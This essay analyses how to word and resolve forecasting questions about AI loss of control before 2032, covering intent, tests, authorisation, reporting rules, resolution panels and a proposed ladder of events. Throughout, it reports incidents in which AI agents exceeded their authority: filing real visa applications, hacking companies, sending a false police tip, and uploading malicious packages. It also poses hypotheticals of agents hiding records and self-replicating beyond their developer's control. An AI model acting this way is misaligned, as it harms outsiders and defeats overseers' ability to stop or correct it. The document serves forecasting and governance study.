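A resolver can usually find out what a system did more easily than why it did it. In another of Alexander's cases, Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over part of the country. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but the market resolved no because the United States did not seem to be trying to take territory. Intent can be even harder to judge for an AI, because governments announce their intentions, while an AI's written reasoning may be missing or misleading.

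If a question leaves out aims, however, it can resolve yes on an event that reveals little about the danger behind the question, as question 16014 probably would. A compromise is to name acts that are hard to explain without the aim. For example, computer forensics could establish whether "the system altered the records its developer uses to monitor it", while "the system schemed" would be very difficult to settle. This wording might wrongly include some accidental log corruption, and it would exclude a system that hid its aims just by behaving well.

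### Tests with real effects

Excluding all incidents that happen during tests would leave out most of the well-documented cases, including some that affected outsiders. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, but the department processed none of them.

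A better rule would count an act if it affected a person or computer that the testers had not made part of the test. This would include the visa applications and exclude a break-in on a simulated network.

The drawback is that some honest mistakes count too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic's hacking tests ran on machines with a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A question writer could exclude acts based on such a mistake, but then the resolver would have to decide what the model had taken to be real.

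### When the instructions were broad

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "cut our cloud bill", and it deletes the company's backups. If the question requires the agent to break an explicit prohibition, the deletion doesn't count, because nobody thought to forbid it. If the question counts every act without explicit permission, it covers nearly everything agents do, since people rarely approve each step. The most sensible test is probably whether the act goes beyond what the person who gave the task would reasonably have understood it to include. Deleting the backups would then count, but resolvers could disagree about less obvious cases.

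US agencies chose something similar in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. Hoefer points out that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

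Under the agencies' definition, an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a hidden message on a web page tells an agent to steal a password, the theft is therefore instructed. This separates misuse from misbehaviour quite well, but it leaves unclear how to classify the agent's action if the message asks for one password and the agent copies the whole disk. A question writer could specify that an instruction covers only what its author asked for and the steps needed to do it. The writer should also mention users, since the definition, as National Law Review reports it, refers only to the operator and adversaries.

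### Harm thresholds and overlapping questions

A question with no harm threshold is easier to settle, but a trivial act can settle it. With a threshold, people have to agree on which harms count. California's AI law has some useful wording for this. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the law does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also excludes harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Even with these rules, a resolver may have to wait years for investigators to agree on the cost of a large disaster.

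The writer can also ask several overlapping questions and combine the forecasts into an index, an approach Sempere credits to CSET. No single imperfect definition then determines the result. The drawbacks are that this takes more work and that forecasting very similar questions is boring.

Asking about a series of increasingly serious events also lets forecasters spot inconsistent answers. If each event requires the one before it, the probabilities can't rise as the events get worse. But such a series would miss a disaster that skipped a step. For example, an agent could shut down a power grid within an hour without hiding anything or escaping from anyone.

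### Which date has to fall before 2032?

"Before 2032" could refer to when the act happens, when it is discovered or when it is made public. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The company detected this 72 days later and told the police in early October. With the same delay, an act on 1 November 2031 would be discovered on 12 January 2032. The answer would be yes if the question used the date of the act, and no if it used the date of discovery or publication.

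Reported delays also depend on the starting date. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare portal before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. TechRadar counts 84 days from the breach itself. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, while TechRadar gives about four months from a breach in May to confirmation.

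The best rule is probably to go by the date of the act and allow extra time for evidence. Suppose unauthorised acts happen at a steady rate, and the share still unpublished halves every m days. If the resolver waits w days after the deadline, the acts still missing amount to about

U = (m / ln 2) × 2^(−w/m)

days' worth. With the median delay of 70 days from Manifold Security's list, about 101 days' worth would be missing on the day of the deadline. After another year, fewer than three days' worth would be. The real loss would be larger, because some incidents may never become public.

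### Who has the evidence?

The developer usually has the best records and good reasons not to share them. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. National Law Review suggests that companies run some investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that legal privilege protects the findings. Even an honest company that followed this advice could leave a resolver with very little to read.

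Disclosures may also be incomplete. An executive of the security company Mitiga wrote in TechRadar that four AI companies disclosed about 30 unauthorised acts during training or testing between July and October 2026, but his own tally is over 80. He sells security services and the article doesn't list the cases, so the higher figure is hard to assess.

Outside evaluators are more independent, but they normally need the developer's permission to see its records. In California, they also lack legal protection from retaliation if they report a danger, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

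Victims have their own logs, which may be harder for an intruding agent to alter. These logs can show that somebody broke in, but rarely what instructions the agent had. Investigators can't always find out by running the agent again, because it may behave differently the next time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem.

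An attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, shows how hard it can be to identify the developer. In May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages were uploaded. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. An impostor could easily have used those names. OpenAI was still investigating in November, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A question that accepted any credible report might already have resolved yes, while one that required the developer's admission would still be open. With evidence like this, it seems right to leave the question open.

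Journalists can get incidents disclosed sooner. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. But a story may rest on one unnamed source, so press reports are safer for finding cases than for settling them.

Courts can force companies to hand over documents, but they are slow, and few cases may reach that stage. The main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta think no one can identify a clearly responsible party when an AI acts by itself. A Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make companies liable for hacking by their agents. If it passed, courts would probably produce more evidence.

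Incident databases mostly depend on the other sources. The OECD's entry on Hugging Face doesn't name OpenAI and says Hugging Face is still investigating, so it reflects only the first few days of the story.

For openly published models, there may be no developer with logs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting on such models and on the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the evidence would be scattered among its victims.

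### What companies have to report

In the United States, a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Existing duties cover only parts of the problem.

| Rule | What it covers | When | Who sees the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A narrow class of critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
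| New York and Illinois laws, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same class | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that a listed company considers material to investors | Four business days | The public |
| US state data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | The people affected, and sometimes regulators |
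| US guidance on control incidents | Uninstructed acts and near-misses | Voluntary | Federal agencies |

No AI breakout had clearly met the American states' definition by the end of November 2026, according to Fischer and Presta. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but only if the law covers the incident. If a company files a report, the state may share it with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The copy they see may leave out what the company calls trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

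OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack, but a published finding from the investigation would be excellent evidence for whoever resolves the question.

The rules will probably change before 2032. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for break-ins during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The White House's Super Intelligence Force says developers must disclose incidents immediately, and officials are designing a process for this. Several bills in Congress would also require incident reporting, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*. A question that refers to "a reportable incident" could change meaning before it is settled, so the writer should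 copy the definition into the criteria.

### Who should decide?

Having one person resolve the question is quick and cheap, but the result then depends heavily on that person's judgement. On the betting site Kalshi, that person is a member of staff.

Relying on a fixed published source removes some of this discretion, but the source can be wrong. Polymarket used a research institute's maps to settle a question about whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Hours before the deadline, someone altered the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. The market paid out, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. Kalshi settled a question about the Oscars' audience using the first figures in the New York Times, although the paper published higher ones the next day. First accounts of AI incidents often change too, so a waiting period before settling the question would help.

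Owners of a cryptocurrency vote on how Polymarket's questions resolve. Voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners, so everyone has an incentive to pick the answer they expect others to pick, which is usually the true one. But traders who had bet on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States once forced a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee objected with two minutes left, too late for voters to change course, and the market resolved yes. Alexander regards this as a real failure of the system, unlike the other disputes he describes, where the rules were ambiguous.

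A panel of experts can judge questions that no published source answers. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, suggests a "resolution council" to do this. One item on the list is how likely a model much larger than GPT-4 is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The list marks this item as possibly unresolvable.

An earlier group of AI researchers volunteered for similar work, including questions about what somebody could have done. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play Othello better than any human. The technology existed by 2020, but perhaps nobody had built the program. A panel could still judge whether the forecaster was right. Questions about loss of control need the same kind of judgement, because they depend on whether anyone could have stopped a system.

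If each of five panellists has an 80 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. In practice, they would all read the same company report and could easily make the same mistake. Panellists who understand the subject may also work for AI companies or own shares in them. Paying qualified outsiders until 2032 would cost more than most forecasting questions are worth.

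Language models might write and resolve questions more cheaply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does both at scale. But Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* found that leading chatbots were still very far from drafting good questions about the war in Ukraine. It would also be odd to let a model decide whether another model from the same company had gone rogue.

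### A ladder for events before 2032

The ladder below is the author's own example, and no platform has used it. Only events between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 count, so the incidents of 2026 can't settle it.

1. An AI system takes a consequential act that its developer, operator and user did not authorise, and the act affects a person or computer outside any test.
2. The system deliberately conceals such an act from its developer by deleting, falsifying or disguising records.
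3. After such an act, the system operates beyond its developer's control for 30 days.
4. Such an act directly causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, not counting falls in share prices.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each require an act that meets step 1, so none of them can be more likely than step 1. They don't require one another, so a sudden disaster can meet step 4 without any concealment or escape.

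Given what happened in 2026, step 1 will almost certainly resolve yes. It is still useful because forecasters can see how the panel handles real cases before it has to judge more serious ones. Step 3 is harder to define and needs the most detailed criteria.

| Point to settle | Rule for step 3 |
|---|---|
| System | Software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Copies that it starts count as part of the same system. |
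| Starting act | The system starts or continues running somewhere without authorisation. An act is authorised if the person who gave the task would reasonably have understood it to include the act. Orders from an intruder, including hidden messages, count as authorisation for what they ask. |
| Beyond control | For 30 consecutive days, the developer, operator and user could not have stopped every copy within 24 hours, even with help from the owners of the computers. If none of them knows that the system is running, they count as unable to stop it. |
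| Choosing to wait | The period ends if one of them is able to stop the system and decides to let it run. A record from the time must show the decision. |
| Tests | At least one copy runs throughout on computers that the testers had not made part of a test. The developer's other servers qualify. |
| Harm | None required. |
| Dates | All 30 days fall before 2032. Evidence may appear until 31 December 2032. |
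| Evidence | An admission by the developer or operator, a finding by a court or public authority, or a report by outside investigators who examined original records. News stories and database entries are not enough alone. |
| Decision | Five panellists with no financial interest in AI companies or in the question each estimate the probability that all the rules were met. The answer is yes if the median is at least 90 per cent, and otherwise no. The panel publishes its reasons. |

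### Two borderline cases

Suppose a travel company's AI agent, without being asked, rents a server with the company's card and installs a copy of itself there so that it can keep checking fares during power cuts. On day 12 an accountant sees the bill and assumes that a colleague rented the server. On day 41 an engineer finds the copy and switches it off.

Under the criteria, the question resolves yes in this case. The company could have stopped the copy with one phone call, but nobody there knew it was running, and receiving a bill for the server doesn't count as knowing about the AI. Most people would find this a disappointing example of loss of control. Requiring the company to try to stop the system and fail would exclude this case, but it would also exclude a far more dangerous system that hid successfully for a year. The broader rule therefore seems better, despite some silly results.

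In the other case, a criminal releases copies of an open model with orders to steal money, spread and keep running. Police arrest him a month later and seize his computer, but the copies carry on for a year and nobody can remove them. The question resolves no, because he ordered the copies to do all of this. Excluding misuse therefore also excludes something many people would call a rogue AI.

The case becomes much harder to judge if the copies stop sending him money and start attacking hospitals. If he would have stopped the attacks, the 30 days could begin with the first one. But he is the main witness to what he wanted, and he has a strong reason to blame the software. If the panel is no more than 70 per cent confident, the answer is no, even though the copies may well have been acting against his wishes.

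Better rules can also change the outcome by changing behaviour. If forecasts for step 3 were high, hosting companies might check their customers more carefully and prevent the event. Sempere calls this a "prevention paradox". A writer could ask for the probability of the event if nobody takes precautions, but that question can't be resolved once somebody does.

The most serious weakness is that the panel can't count a system nobody finds. Let p be the probability that the event happens, s the probability that the evidence then convinces the panel in time, and f the probability of a mistaken yes if it doesn't happen. The probability that the question resolves yes is

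P(yes) = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

With invented figures of 20 per cent for p, 60 per cent for s and 1 per cent for f, the question has a 12.8 per cent chance of resolving yes. Someone who sees that forecast but thinks s could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent can conclude only that p is between about 15 and 30 per cent. Forecasters could estimate s separately, but those estimates would be very hard to score because nobody would know how many systems had stayed hidden.
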